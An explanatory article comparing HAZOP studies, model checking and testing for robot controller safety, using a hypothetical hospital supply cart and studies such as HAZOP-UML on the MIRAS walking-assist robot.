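# HAZOP and model checking for robot controllers: where they suffice and where they fall short

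## Robot controllers, hazards and the two questions of a safety analysis

A robot controller is the software that turns sensor readings and human commands into a robot's movements. Engineers can assess its safety with two well-established methods. In a hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, a group of people examines a design part by part, looking for ways the robot could depart from what its designers intended. HAZOP dates from the 1970s, is most widely used in the chemical and similar industries, and relies on the group's imagination and experience. In model checking, which comes from computer science, a program searches every state that a mathematical model of the controller can reach for one that breaks a stated rule. Model checking can produce a proof, but the proof applies to the model, not the physical robot.

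Guiochet (2016), in *Hazard analysis of human-robot interactions with HAZOP-UML*, gives several reasons why safety engineering is difficult for robots: they move through unstructured places that their designers do not know in advance, they work close to people or in physical contact with them, and their software makes decisions that are hard to predict. But every robot controller runs the same basic loop. It takes in readings, decides what to do and drives the motors or brakes. The world changes a little during each pass, and then the loop starts again.

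### A hospital supply cart

One example is a cart that carries linen and medicines along hospital corridors. Every 0.1 s, its controller reads its inputs, chooses a mode and commands a speed. This interval is called the control step. Five variables describe everything the controller receives or decides.

| Variable | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Mode | Idle, Drive, Slow, Stop, Fault |
| Commanded speed | 0, 0.3 or 1.0 m/s |
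| Distance reading | clear (over 2 m), near (0.5 to 2 m), blocked (under 0.5 m) |
| Freshness flag | fresh, stale |
| Emergency button | pressed, released |

In Idle, the cart waits for a job. During a job, a clear reading puts it in Drive at 1.0 m/s, a near reading puts it in Slow at 0.3 m/s, and a blocked reading or a press of the button puts it in Stop. In Fault, the cart stands still, and only a member of staff can end this state. The freshness flag shows whether the distance reading is a new measurement or a repeated old value. The first version of the controller ignores this flag.

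The brakes slow the cart by 1 m/s every second. Braking distance is the square of the speed divided by twice the deceleration, v²/2a, which is 0.5 m from full speed and 4.5 cm from slow speed. The controller can also take up to one control step to detect an obstacle, and at full speed the cart travels another 0.1 m in that time. The cart may therefore need 0.6 m to stop, but the reading only turns to blocked at 0.5 m. This is why the cart has a Slow mode. When an obstacle comes into view at 2 m, the cart slows to 0.3 m/s with about 1.4 m still to go.

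A *state* is the values of all the variables at one moment. The table allows 5 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 180 combinations, some of which should never occur, such as Stop with a commanded speed of 1.0 m/s. A *trace* is a sequence of states that the system can pass through. For example, a cart in Drive gets a near reading, switches to Slow, gets a blocked reading and stops. The controller's *behavioural repertoire* is the range of distinct behaviours it can produce over all the situations it may meet. The cart's repertoire consists of waiting, driving, creeping, braking and standing still. A learned controller, whose behaviour comes wholly or partly from training, can have a repertoire too large for anyone to write down.

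### Hazard, harm, risk and failure

*Harm* is injury to people, or damage to property or the environment. A *hazard* is a state of the robot and its surroundings that can lead to harm. *Safety*, a textbook chapter from Carnegie Mellon University, gives the example of a delivery robot that drives too fast along the pavement while failing to recognise pedestrians. This state is a hazard even when nobody is in the robot's way and no harm results.

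One hazard is that the cart is moving at 1.0 m/s with a person less than 0.6 m ahead. None of the 180 states contains this hazard, because the controller's variables don't include the person's true position, only a reading that may be wrong or old. A safety analysis of this hazard must therefore cover the corridor as well as the software.

*Risk* combines how often harm occurs with how severe it is. A bruised shin every month and a broken hip every ten years are both risks, but a hospital would weigh them differently. A safety integrity level (SIL) is one of four grades in the standard IEC 61508 for how dependable a safety function, such as the cart's automatic stop, must be. According to an overview by the standard's publisher, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC, 2022), a SIL 1 function reduces a risk by a factor of 10 to 100, and a SIL 4 function reduces it by a factor of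 10,000 to 100,000.

*Failure* has a narrower meaning in engineering than in ordinary speech. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, defines it in *Engineering a Safer World* as the inability of a component or system to perform its intended function. The intended function is whatever the requirements specify, under the conditions they assume. Leveson points out that if a driver brakes too late and hits the car in front, nobody would conclude that the brakes had failed. The brakes worked as designed, but avoiding the collision required more than they were designed to do.

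The cart can get into the same position. Suppose a nurse steps out of a doorway 0.4 m in front of it while it is in Drive. The sensor reports blocked, the controller commands a stop at the next step, and the brakes deliver their full 1 m/s². The cart still hits her, at about 0.6 m/s if a whole control step passes before the stop command, even though every part meets its requirements. A lower speed past doorways would help, but making the sensor or brakes do more consistently what they already do would not.

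### Accidents in which every part worked

The Mars Polar Lander had sensors in its legs that signalled contact with the ground. When the legs unfolded during the descent, the sensors produced spurious signals, as engineers expected of that hardware. The programmers had worked from the requirement that such a signal meant a landing, so their software shut down the descent engines while the craft was still in the air, and it crashed. Leveson calls this a component interaction accident because the legs and the software both behaved as specified, but the designers had not accounted for how they would interact.

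Another of her examples is less clear-cut than she presents it. Trevor Kletz, a safety adviser in the British chemical industry, described it in *Black Boxes and Accident Investigations*, a company newsletter of October 1981. A computer controlling a batch reactor was programmed to respond to any plant fault by sounding an alarm and leaving all the controls unchanged. One day it received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil. Catalyst had just gone into the reactor, and the computer had only begun to increase the flow of cooling water, so the flow stayed low. While the operators were checking the oil level, the reactor overheated, the relief valve opened and the contents escaped into the atmosphere.

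*A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (Leveson, 2004) presents this as an accident with no component failures. But by Kletz's account, the operators found that the oil level was normal and the signal false, so something in the instruments around the gearbox had arguably failed. Leveson's larger point still holds, because a true low-oil signal at the same moment would also have held the cooling water flow fixed. The hazard lay in a blanket instruction that applied regardless of what the reactor was doing.

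A controller that follows its specification perfectly will also carry out any mistakes in it. The IEC overview cites a study of 34 incidents with control systems in chemical plants and machinery, published by HSE Books, the publishing arm of Britain's Health and Safety Executive. The study attributed 44 per cent of the incidents primarily to the specification and 15 per cent to design and implementation. The sample is small, and the share for mobile robots could easily be different.

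Leveson concludes that safety is a property of a whole system in its surroundings, and that calling a single valve "safe" means nothing unless we know which plant it is in. The same is true of the cart's software. If the unchanged software runs on a cart whose brakes decelerate it at only 0.5 m/s², the braking distance from full speed doubles to 1 m.

### Finding hazards and verifying rules

Safety analysts need to find out what could go wrong with a controller and whether it obeys a given rule in every case. A HAZOP addresses the first question. Its members attach guide words, short prompts such as No or Late, to each part of a design and discuss what would follow. Model checking addresses the second, once somebody has written the rule in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about traces.

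These do different jobs, rather than the same job with different degrees of rigor, as the first version of the cart's controller shows. Its rule is that whenever the distance reading is blocked, the commanded speed is 0. This rule holds in every state the controller can reach, and a model checker would correctly report that. Now suppose the cart is approaching a parked bed, and its distance sensor shares a data link with other equipment. The sensor's specification allows it to repeat its last value while the link is busy, provided it sets the flag to stale.

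| Time | True gap to the bed | Distance reading | Freshness flag | Mode and speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 s | 2.1 m | clear | fresh | Drive, 1.0 m/s |
| 0.1 s | 2.0 m | clear | stale | Drive, 1.0 m/s |
| 1.0 s | 1.1 m | clear | stale | Drive, 1.0 m/s |
| 1.6 s | 0.5 m | clear | stale | Drive, 1.0 m/s |
| 2.1 s | 0 m | clear | stale | Drive, 1.0 m/s |

At 1.6 s the cart has only its bare braking distance left, and half a second later it runs into the bed at full speed. The rule holds on every line of the table, because the reading never becomes blocked. The sensor kept to its specification too. There is nothing wrong with the proof; it is a proof about a rule that leaves out the case that mattered. Proving more rules of the same sort would not help unless somebody thought of stale readings, and thinking of stale readings is a HAZOP team's work. ("Late", applied to "distance reading",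 gets there fairly directly.)

Even if the team's analysis and rule are correct, the controller can still break the rule. Suppose the team finds the problem and records that the cart must not keep moving on a stale reading, but a programmer adds a check of the flag to Drive and forgets Slow. The controller then breaks the rule whenever a reading goes stale while the cart is creeping past an obstacle. Another meeting might catch this if someone asked about that mode. A model checker would catch it without anyone having to ask, provided that the model matched the code.

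A good answer to either question is not guaranteed to be complete. Guiochet states that his form of HAZOP does not identify all hazards, and that no single technique can. The reactor in Kletz's newsletter had already been through a HAZOP-type study, but the people who did it treated the computer as a black box that would do what they wanted, so they never worked out how it would respond to each departure from normal running. *Safety* lists what can still cause an accident after a successful verification: wrong assumptions about the environment, incomplete requirements, and behaviour that the formal model does not capture. The trace with the bed is an example of incomplete requirements, and a wet floor that halves the braking would be an example of a wrong assumption.

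### What testing can and cannot settle

The obvious alternative is to test the cart by running it. Kletz recommended exhaustive testing of the software written for a particular plant, under normal conditions and abnormal ones such as power failures and lost signals. He also warned that software problems can stay hidden until a rare combination of conditions occurs, which makes exhaustive testing hard to achieve.

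Even the cart has too many possible input sequences to test them all. At each control step it can receive any of 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 combinations of distance reading, freshness flag and button. One second holds ten steps, so there are 12¹⁰, or about 62 billion, possible one-second input sequences. Testing one per second would take nearly 2,000 years. A great many of these sequences lead to the same few states, and a sensible tester would not try them all. But to know which ones are safe to skip, the tester has to look at how the controller works inside. That is already a step towards model checking, which needs to examine at most 180 states here.

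Testing is even harder for robots that move among people, because the inputs include whatever the people do. Guiochet thinks nobody can guarantee to have tested even all the main scenarios. In *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems*, Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues (2019) likewise hold that testing and simulation alone can neither ensure that an autonomous robot is correct nor provide enough evidence to certify it. One would expect this view from specialists in formal methods, the mathematical techniques that include model checking, but the number of possible inputs does not depend on their specialism.

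Testing cannot reveal everything that could go wrong either. A week of trials on an idle data link would never produce a stale reading, and a tester who thought to overload the link would already have found the hazard on paper. Trials do sometimes reveal problems that nobody in a meeting foresaw, and unlike the other two methods, they involve the actual cart. Someone has to measure whether it brakes at 1 m/s² with a full load on a freshly mopped floor, because a HAZOP team can only question that figure and in a model it is only an assumption.

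## How a HAZOP study works

HAZOP began in 1963 at Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), a major British chemical company, and became public in the 1970s. Three people at ICI met three days a week for four months to go through the design of a new phenol plant. They started with critical examination, a technique in which a team looks for alternatives to each feature of a design. They later asked instead how each feature could deviate from what its designers intended, as HAZOP teams still do.

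ICI refined these "operability studies" for about a decade before H. G. Lawley published the first paper on them in 1974. That year an explosion destroyed a chemical works at Flixborough in England, and engineers soon filled a one-week safety course that taught the method. Kletz, ICI's safety adviser at the time, turned the notes from such courses into a 1983 text, the first formal publication to use the name HAZOP. The international guide is now IEC's *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016), the second edition of the standard IEC 61882. In September 2026, IEC listed that edition as current, with no successor in preparation.

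### Before the first meeting

Whoever commissions the study first fixes its scope. For the hospital cart, a sensible scope would cover the cart, the corridors and the staff who load it, and leave the computer that schedules jobs for another study. The team won't examine anything outside the scope, so a careless choice can leave a hazard unnoticed. Rushton, Gowers and colleagues, in *Hazard and Operability Study of Offshore Installations*, surveyed ten offshore operating companies for Britain's Health and Safety Executive in the early 1990s. They found that companies varied in how they handled start-up, shut-down and maintenance, which are likely to be more dangerous than normal running. For the cart, the equivalents are loading, charging and restarting after a fault.

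IEC recommends a team of specialists from several disciplines under a trained and experienced leader, preferably with a recorder to write down the findings. Sojka (2023), in *Safety analysis*, a lecture at the Czech Technical University in Prague, puts the best size at 4 to 10 people. The cart's team might have six: a leader from outside the project, a recorder, the programmer who wrote the controller, the engineer who chose the sensor and brakes, a nurse who loads carts, and a technician who will repair them. The nurse matters as much as the engineers because she may be the only one who knows that staff hang laundry bags over the front of the cart.

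The team then needs the system in parts that are small enough for someone to state exactly what each one is for. A part can be a piece of equipment, a signal or a step in a procedure. Large parts make the study quicker, while complex or dangerous systems call for small ones. Each part has parameters (IEC calls them properties), such as the pressure in a pipe or the value of a signal. The design intent is the range of behaviour that the designer wants from these parameters. For two of the cart's signals, it might read as follows:

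- **Distance reading:** every 0.1 s, the sensor delivers a new measurement of the gap to the nearest object ahead, correctly classed as clear, near or blocked.
- **Speed command:** every 0.1 s, the controller sends the motors and brakes the speed that belongs to the current mode, and they carry it out.

The word "new" matters because a team that used the sensor's own specification as the design intent would regard a repeated old value as normal.

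### The guide words

The team combines each guide word with a parameter to suggest a deviation. IEC gives seven basic guide words and four more for time and order. The examples below come from an imaginary instruction to add catalyst to a reactor.

| Guide word | Meaning | Example: "add catalyst" |
|---|---|---|
| No | Nothing of the design intent happens | No catalyst goes in |
| More | A quantity is too high | Too much catalyst |
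| Less | A quantity is too low | Too little catalyst |
| As well as | Something extra happens | Water goes in with the catalyst |
| Part of | Only some of the intent happens | One of the catalyst's two ingredients is missing |
| Reverse | The logical opposite happens | The reactor's contents flow back into the catalyst tank |
| Other than | Something else happens instead | A different chemical goes in |
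| Early | Too soon by the clock | Catalyst goes in ten minutes ahead of schedule |
| Late | Too late by the clock | Catalyst goes in ten minutes behind schedule |
| Before | Too soon in the sequence | Catalyst goes in before the cooling water is on |
| After | Too late in the sequence | Catalyst goes in after an ingredient that should follow it |

Sojka writes the examination as three nested loops. For each part of the design, the team takes each parameter, applies each guide word to it, and asks whether the resulting deviation is credible. If it is, they look for its causes and consequences, note any existing safeguards, and decide whether someone needs to act. Looping over the guide words first should in principle give the same results.

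The cart's two signals and the eleven guide words make 22 pairs. Some mean very little, such as "Reverse" with "distance reading", and the leader normally removes these in advance. This saves time, but the leader alone then decides which pairs the team won't discuss.

### A worksheet for the cart

The table shows eight of the rows that the cart's team might write for the first version of the controller. It does not list the emergency button, which is a safeguard in every row if someone reaches it in time.

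| Guide word and parameter | Deviation | Possible cause | Consequence | Other safeguards | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No, distance reading | No new measurement arrives | The data link is busy, so the sensor repeats its last value | The cart drives on at 1.0 m/s with an old "clear" value and hits whatever is ahead | None: the flag turns stale, but the controller ignores it | The cart must not keep moving on a stale reading |
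| More, distance reading | The reading is longer than the true gap | A glass door reflects too little of the sensor's light | The cart slows or stops too late | None | Try the sensor on glass and dark objects |
| Less, distance reading | The reading is shorter than the true gap | A laundry bag hangs in front of the sensor | The cart creeps or stops for no good reason | Staff can see the bag | Move the sensor or the hooks |
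| Late, distance reading | A new measurement arrives after a delay | The sensor processes it slowly | At full speed, the cart travels 0.1 m further for every 0.1 s of delay | None: the flag stays fresh | Ask the supplier for the longest possible delay |
| No, speed command | No command reaches the motors | The controller crashes | Unknown: the motors may brake or hold their last speed | Unknown | Find out what the motors do without a command |
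| More, speed command | The command is 1.0 m/s in Slow | Programming error | The cart may need 0.6 m to stop, but "blocked" only starts at 0.5 m | None | Check that the program can never do this |
| Reverse, speed command | The cart moves backwards | A technician swaps two motor wires | The cart backs into people whom its sensor cannot detect | None | Fit connectors that go in only one way |
| Early, speed command | The cart sets off too soon | A job arrives while a nurse is still loading | The cart strikes the nurse or drags her arm | None | Make the nurse confirm that loading is finished |

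The first row describes the accident with the parked bed and shows why a HAZOP needs a meeting. The leader reads out "No, distance reading", and somebody asks what the controller receives when there is no reading. The engineer who chose the sensor knows that it repeats the last value, and the programmer knows that the controller never checks the freshness flag. Neither fact is alarming on its own, but together they create the hazard.

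The guide word "late" leads to a similar accident with a different cause. A delayed measurement is still new, so the flag marks it as fresh, and checking the flag would not prevent the accident. A team that stopped after the first row would miss this.

"No, speed command" has produced a question instead of a finding, which is common. Sojka's sample worksheet for a remotely operated robot includes almost the same question, whether the motor brakes when its control signal disappears. "Less, distance reading" is mainly an operability problem, the "OP" in HAZOP. It could become a safety problem if staff got so tired of the cart stopping for no reason that they started disabling its sensor.

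The "More, speed command" row requires checking every path through the program, which a model checker can do once someone has written the row as a formula.

### Closing the study

Finding remedies is not the main purpose of the meetings, so the team records its recommendations and the designers work out the details later. Somebody must then confirm that each action is complete before the study closes. At most of the companies that Rushton and colleagues surveyed, the project engineer or the operating side of the business did this. Only a small minority had a second party verify it, so the people who declared a problem solved often had a schedule to keep.

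The team should also review the changed design, because a fix can introduce new deviations. For example, if the cart now stops whenever its reading is out of date, a busy data link could delay the reading and leave the cart blocking a fire door.

Companies also differ in what they write down. Some companies in the survey recorded an entry for every guide word, while others recorded only what needed action. In the second kind of record, a missing row could mean that the team considered a deviation and dismissed it, or that they never considered it. Rushton and colleagues concluded that incomplete records seriously undermine any later attempt to check a study's quality.

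### How HAZOP differs from FMEA and fault trees

Engineers often use two other methods alongside HAZOP, and Sojka distinguishes them by the direction of the search. Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from a fault, such as a broken sensor, and works forward to its effects. Fault tree analysis starts from an unwanted outcome, such as the cart hitting someone, and works back to the combinations of events that could cause it. HAZOP starts in the middle, from a deviation, and works in both directions, which makes it well suited to finding the stale reading. An FMEA of the cart's components could overlook the stale reading, because a sensor that repeats its last value is working as specified. A fault tree analysis could find it, but only if the analyst already knew that a reading can be old.

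### What the method assumes

A HAZOP looks for departures from a design intent, so the team needs a clear statement of that intent. IEC warns that the value of a study depends on how complete and accurate the design description is, and treats verifying the intent as a separate task. It adds that most documented intents cover only basic functions under normal conditions. If the cart's documents said only that "the sensor detects obstacles", the team could not tell when a reading counts as late.

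Some hazards involve no departure from the design intent. For example, a nurse might step out of a doorway just in front of the moving cart. A team that applied the guide words only to the cart's signals could fill in every row of the worksheet without considering this hazard.

A good leader would not be that strict. IEC suggests applying guide words to things such as access and the work environment too, and applying "Less" to "distance at which a person first comes into view" would lead the team to consider the doorway. But someone has to choose that distance as a parameter first, and IEC acknowledges that the choice of parameters is partly subjective. The guide words provide systematic coverage only of the parameters the team has listed.

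The design intent and the way people use the system must also stay the same after the study. Kenny (2019), in *HAZOP Revalidation and Focus on Major Accident Hazards*, describes a case at ExxonMobil's Fawley site in southern England where this did not happen. An earlier assessment had rated the risk of overfilling certain towers as low, partly because a high-level alarm would warn the operators. In 2018 a team looked at the plant's records and found that the worst tower's alarm had gone off 14 times since that assessment. Interruptions to the steam supply were forcing two or three unplanned shutdowns a year, and the liquid could rise past the alarm during the restarts that followed. Operators could get used to an alarm that sounded during restarts, so the team no longer counted on them to respond to it.

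The extra restarts had made the dangerous event about ten times as frequent as estimated in the earlier assessment. The unit had eight similar towers, so the team recorded eight medium risks. The earlier HAZOP had identified the hazard, but its frequency estimate had gone out of date because of changes that were each too small to prompt a new study.

Finally, HAZOP assumes that the team can imagine what a deviation would involve. Rushton and colleagues note that a team can consider the right deviation and still miss a cause or a consequence. The consultancy Primatech warns that going through a design part by part makes some causes harder to see, because a loss of power or a flood can affect several parts at once. If the cart's battery voltage dipped, the distance reading might freeze just as the brakes weakened. A team that considered these effects in separate sessions might record two minor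 problems. Primatech recommends adding a "global" part that represents the whole system.

### How many hazards a HAZOP finds

Researchers can't count all the hazards a study missed, only those that have come to light since, so they compare its findings with actual accidents or with what other analysts found in the same system. In *On the reliability and validity of safety analysis* (1985), Suokas tested HAZOP and another method, work safety analysis, by having analysts study the same object independently and by checking the methods against accident records. The analyses produced a lot of information that was useful for preventing accidents, but they had obvious gaps. Suokas attributed many of the omissions to the way both methods search, which is closer to a rule of thumb than to an algorithm. HAZOP teams use guide words to decide where to look, but they have to identify the hazards themselves.

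In *Evaluation of the validity of four hazard identification methods with event descriptions*, Suokas and Pyy (1988) measured how much HAZOP and three other methods miss. They collected descriptions of 51 incidents at seven Finnish process plants, added 18 from a databank, and judged which of the contributing factors each method would have identified.

| Where the contributing factor lay | Share the methods would have identified |
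|---|---|
| Physical equipment and processes | 66% |
| Human actions | 49% |
| Management and information | 33% |
| All factors | 55% |

Maintenance errors, design errors and wrong diagnoses of the process state were the hardest to identify. On these figures, a plant that relied on such methods would still have been vulnerable to nearly half of the factors that contributed to its incidents.

The figures cover the four methods together, so HAZOP's own score could be different. They also rest on the researchers' judgement of what an analysis would have found, not on what real teams found. It is easier to believe in hindsight that a method would have caught a problem, so the true shares may well be lower. The incidents are also nearly forty years old and come from process plants, so the percentages can't be assumed to hold for robots. The ranking is more likely to hold, since guide words fit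 a pressure or a speed more naturally than a misunderstanding between two shifts. Pasman and Rogers, in *HAZOP*, likewise count weak coverage of human error and organisational failure among the method's known drawbacks.

More recent evidence, from the industry itself, is more favourable. Kenny reports that at Fawley only two root causes of potentially serious incidents in 2017 and 2018 were linked to the site's risk assessment and management system. He also found that each new HAZOP of the same unit turned up fewer medium and higher risks than the one before. *Assessing the completeness of safeguard identification in hazards and operability (HAZOP) studies* (2025), an Indonesian case study of oil and gas facilities, found that teams also got better at identifying safeguards as the studies were repeated.

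Kenny, who works for the company, thinks the numbers fell because earlier studies had already found the higher risks and the site had dealt with them. That is probably most of the explanation, but the numbers would also fall if each team used the same guide words on the same drawings and missed the same things. The eight medium risks in the towers came from a different kind of study, which started from alarm records and other plant data instead of going through the whole design again.

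### What a study costs

A HAZOP study of a medium-sized chemical plant covers around 1,200 pieces of equipment and piping and takes about 40 meetings. Pasman and Rogers recommend limiting meetings to half a day, because a team gets much less done in the afternoon after a morning session. With six people, 40 half-day meetings take 120 person-days, not counting the time to prepare drawings and follow up actions. The team still has to cover 30 items per meeting, or about eight minutes each if a meeting lasts four hours. The cart, with its five variables, would probably need only two or three half-day meetings.

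Much of this time is spent on repetition, because the same accident can come up under several guide words and in several parts of the plant. Rushton and colleagues see this as a strength, since a team that misses a hazard once may catch it the next time, but they also say the tedium makes people less willing to suggest anything. Companies also repeat the whole study about every five years because their plants change. ExxonMobil now alternates full studies with shorter ones that look only at what has changed, which Kenny says saves a very large site several team-weeks a year.

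Researchers have been trying to automate some of the work since the 1970s, with widely varying results. Pasman and Rogers cite one program for which reviewers judged only 10 to 30 per cent of the scenarios correct and useful, while other developers claimed much better figures. In *Automated HAZOP revisited* (2017), Taylor reviewed more than 30 years of applying such programs and found that they had still not replaced the expensive manual studies.

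## HAZOP applied to software and robots

The cart's HAZOP team applied guide words to two signals, as a chemical plant team would to the flow in a pipe. This was manageable because the cart has only five variables. A larger robot may exchange a hundred different messages with people and its own parts, and many of its hazards come from how these messages interact. A command might arrive before the robot has finished the previous step, or a program might check the battery in one mode but not in another.

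### From pipes to signals

Physics limits how liquid behaves in a plant, where it can only leak out along a pipe's route and takes time to fill a tank. But a software signal can jump from any value to any other in a single control step, go to the wrong component, or repeat an old value that looks exactly like a new one. A team studying software therefore has to ask whether each signal arrives, when, in what order, with what value and at which component.

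Dogramadzi, Giannaccini and colleagues (2014), in *Environmental Hazard Analysis*, describe two adaptations of HAZOP for computers. Def Stan 00-58, a standard from the UK Ministry of Defence, keeps the usual guide words and adds advice on applying them to computer-based systems. SHARD, a method from the University of York, replaces them with six guide words that its developers drew from a survey of software failures. Applied to the cart's distance reading, they might give these deviations:

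| SHARD guide word | Meaning | Example for the distance reading |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | The signal does not arrive when it should | The data link drops a reading |
| Commission | The signal arrives when it should not | The sensor sends a reading during its own start-up test |
| Early | The signal arrives too soon | A reading arrives while the controller is still processing the last one |
| Late | The signal arrives too late | A reading describes the corridor as it was 0.3 s ago |
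| Coarse | The value is not a legal one | The reading is a code that means neither clear, near nor blocked |
| Subtle | The value is legal but wrong | The reading is "clear" with a bed 1 m ahead |

"Coarse" and "subtle" are the most useful additions because they call for different safeguards. The controller can reject a coarse error from the value alone, since the value isn't on its list. To recognise a subtle error, like the one that made the cart hit the parked bed, it needs other information, such as the freshness flag or a second sensor.

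Dogramadzi and colleagues argue that an internal fault can affect safety only if it changes the system's outward behaviour. A team that covered every possible failure at the system's boundary would therefore have covered every failure that can affect safety. This is a good reason to concentrate on signals, but the team must still know how the software responds to each one. The people who studied the reactor in Kletz's newsletter did not know this, and they missed what the computer would do in response to a false alarm.

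### The three diagrams of HAZOP-UML

Guiochet's method, HAZOP-UML, applies guide words to diagrams instead of individual signals. The diagrams are drawn in the Unified Modeling Language (UML), a standard notation software engineers use to plan a system before writing it. His main example is MIRAS, a wheeled robot with two handles that helps patients stand up, walk and sit down. It can also drive itself across a room to a seated patient and raise an alarm if the patient has a physiological problem.

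A *use case* describes one task, such as standing up, together with its conditions. Preconditions must hold before the task starts, postconditions when it ends, and invariants, such as a speed limit of 20 cm/s, throughout. A *sequence diagram* lists, in order, the messages that people and components exchange during a single run of the task in which everything goes well. A *state machine* shows the robot's modes and the events that move it from one mode to another.

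Guiochet gives six guide words for conditions. One precondition for standing up is that the battery has enough charge, and each guide word suggests a different way the robot could get this wrong.

| Guide word | Meaning for a condition | Example for the battery check |
|---|---|---|
| No | The robot does not evaluate the condition | It starts to lift the patient without checking the charge |
| Other than | The robot takes a false condition as true, or the reverse | It judges a nearly empty battery to be sufficient |
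| As well as | The condition holds, but so does something unexpected | The charge is sufficient, but the charging cable is still plugged in |
| Part of | The robot evaluates only part of the condition | It allows for standing up but not for sitting down again |
| Early | The robot evaluates the condition too soon | It checks the charge an hour before the patient stands up |
| Late | The robot evaluates the condition too late | It checks the charge with the patient already half standing |

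Guiochet describes standing up with nine conditions, so applying the six guide words to each gives 54 possible deviations for this task alone. Analysts may disagree about which guide word a deviation belongs under, but Guiochet accepts this because the aim is to find the hazard, and the guide word has no use after that.

### A low battery during standing up

Guiochet works through the battery condition with the guide words No and Other than. In outline, the analysis goes as follows:

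| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Task and condition | Standing up; the battery has enough charge |
| Deviation | The robot starts the task with too little charge |
| Effect on the task | The robot stops partway |
| Effect in the real world | The patient loses balance and falls |
| Severity | Severe |
| Recommendation | Work out the worst-case power consumption beforehand and display the battery time left |
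| Hazard | Fall of the patient due to imbalance caused by the robot |

The two columns for effects improve on the cart's worksheet, which had only one for consequences. Stopping partway is usually the safe response for the cart, but a patient leaning on MIRAS with bent knees needs it to keep working. An analyst who recorded only the effect on the task could easily miss this, especially if they were used to vehicles.

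The analyst uses the hazard's number to link it to every table row and recommendation that concerns it. Another recommendation for the same hazard is that the robot regularly send a short signal to the medical staff's control panel, which raises an alarm if the signal stops. This addresses the omission of a message, which staff could otherwise mistake for the robot having nothing to report.

### Messages and changes of mode

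For sequence diagrams, Guiochet applies guide words to five attributes of each message. The cart could have deviations of all five kinds:

| Attribute of the message | Example of a deviation |
|---|---|
| Place in the order | The cart receives "go" before "loading finished" |
| Time | The stop command reaches the brakes half a second late |
| Sender and receiver | A job meant for one cart goes to two |
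| Condition for sending | The controller sends "go" with the emergency button pressed |
| Content | The speed command is 1.0 m/s instead of 0.3 m/s |

Each message has 29 pairs of attribute and guide word, but many do not apply to a particular robot. In one of his projects, the sender and receiver guide words did not apply because the study involved only one robot and one person. The analyst also never used "Less than", meaning that a message is sent less often than intended, because the diagrams did not specify how often to send anything. "Less than" would be unusable for the cart too if its diagram did not include "every 0.1 s". An analyst can apply the guide words only to what the diagram contains, just as an ordinary HAZOP depends on a clear design intent.

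In a state machine, an analyst can vary the event that triggers a change of mode, its condition, the resulting mode and the accompanying action. For example, MIRAS switches to its standing-up mode once the patient has gripped both handles. If the guide word "other than" is applied to that condition, the robot could start lifting a patient who is holding only one handle. If "no" is applied to the alarm for a physiological problem, the patient is ill and no help has been called.

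### Three robots, three analysts

Guiochet's laboratory, LAAS in Toulouse, tested HAZOP-UML in three research projects: PHRIENDS (2006–2009), MIRAS (2009–2013) and SAPHARI (2011–2015). PHRIENDS and SAPHARI both concerned a robot arm on a mobile base that shares a workplace with factory workers. For each project, the laboratory recruited an engineer or young researcher as the analyst and trained them in the method. The analyst drew the diagrams and had robotics and domain experts check them, including hospital doctors for MIRAS. The analyst then worked through the deviations alone, a colleague from the laboratory revised the tables, and the experts discussed the resulting hazards and recommendations.

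Guiochet counts a deviation as "analysed" if the analyst considered it and "interpreted" if it turned out to mean something for that robot.

| | PHRIENDS | MIRAS | SAPHARI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use cases | 9 | 11 | 15 |
| Conditions | 39 | 45 | 54 |
| Deviations of conditions, analysed | 297 | 317 | 324 |
| Deviations of conditions, interpreted | 179 | 134 | 65 |
| Messages | 91 | 52 | 122 |
| Deviations of messages, analysed | 1,397 | 676 | 2,196 |
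| Deviations of messages, interpreted | 589 | 163 | 87 |
| Interpreted deviations with a recommendation | 394 | 157 | 86 |
| Hazards found | 21 | 16 | 28 |

Each study took less than half a person-month, compared with the 120 person-days of meetings for a medium-sized chemical plant. Guiochet does not break this figure down, so it is unclear how much of the experts' time it includes. If half a person-month is ten eight-hour days, the SAPHARI analyst spent less than two minutes on each of 2,520 deviations, which is believable only because the analyst dismissed most of them.

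The analysts interpreted 45 per cent of the deviations in PHRIENDS, 30 per cent in MIRAS and 6 per cent in SAPHARI. PHRIENDS and SAPHARI involved similar robots in similar places, so the difference between them probably comes more from the analysts and their diagrams than from the robots. Yet SAPHARI, with the fewest interpreted deviations, produced the longest list of hazards. Only one analyst studied each robot. It would have been useful to have two study the same robot separately, as Suokas did with conventional HAZOP.

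The analyst considers one deviation at a time, so the number of deviations grows only in proportion to the number of conditions and messages, and Guiochet concludes that there was no combinatorial explosion. But a low battery and a lost alarm, for example, might be catastrophic together even if each is tolerable alone. SAPHARI's 2,520 deviations could form about 3.2 million such pairs, and nobody examined them systematically.

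An analyst working alone can also miss problems that a team would find. Guiochet doesn't hold HAZOP meetings because the experts have already put their knowledge into the diagrams, and the analyst lists assumptions for them to confirm afterwards. But the cart's team found the stale reading because the engineer and the programmer each knew half of the explanation and were in the same room. A lone analyst would find it only if the diagrams showed the sensor repeating old values, or if the analyst thought to list "readings are always new" as an assumption.

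### What HAZOP-UML added on MIRAS

A safety analyst and robotics experts also carried out a preliminary hazard analysis of MIRAS in workshops. This early, less detailed search for hazards identified 8 of the 16 hazards in the final list, while HAZOP-UML identified all 16.

The hazards that the workshops missed include a patient falling with no alarm or a late one, which Guiochet rates as severe, and the robot getting in the way of medical staff during an emergency. HAZOP-UML identified the fall hazard 11 times in the use cases, 13 times in the messages and 32 times in the state machine. It identified the obstruction hazard only once, in the use cases, so an analyst who skipped that row would have missed it too.

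The comparison favours HAZOP-UML, but it isn't fair. A preliminary analysis is meant to be quick and comes first, so the HAZOP-UML analyst may have built on its results. The list of 16 hazards also includes only what these methods found, and MIRAS may have had others that both missed.

Guiochet applied the state machine guide words only to MIRAS, whose diagram had 9 states and 19 transitions. He found 215 deviations, 161 of which led to recommendations, but no hazards beyond those found with the other two diagrams. He still thinks this part is worth doing because it reveals further causes and remedies. A team short of time would do better to start with the use cases and messages.

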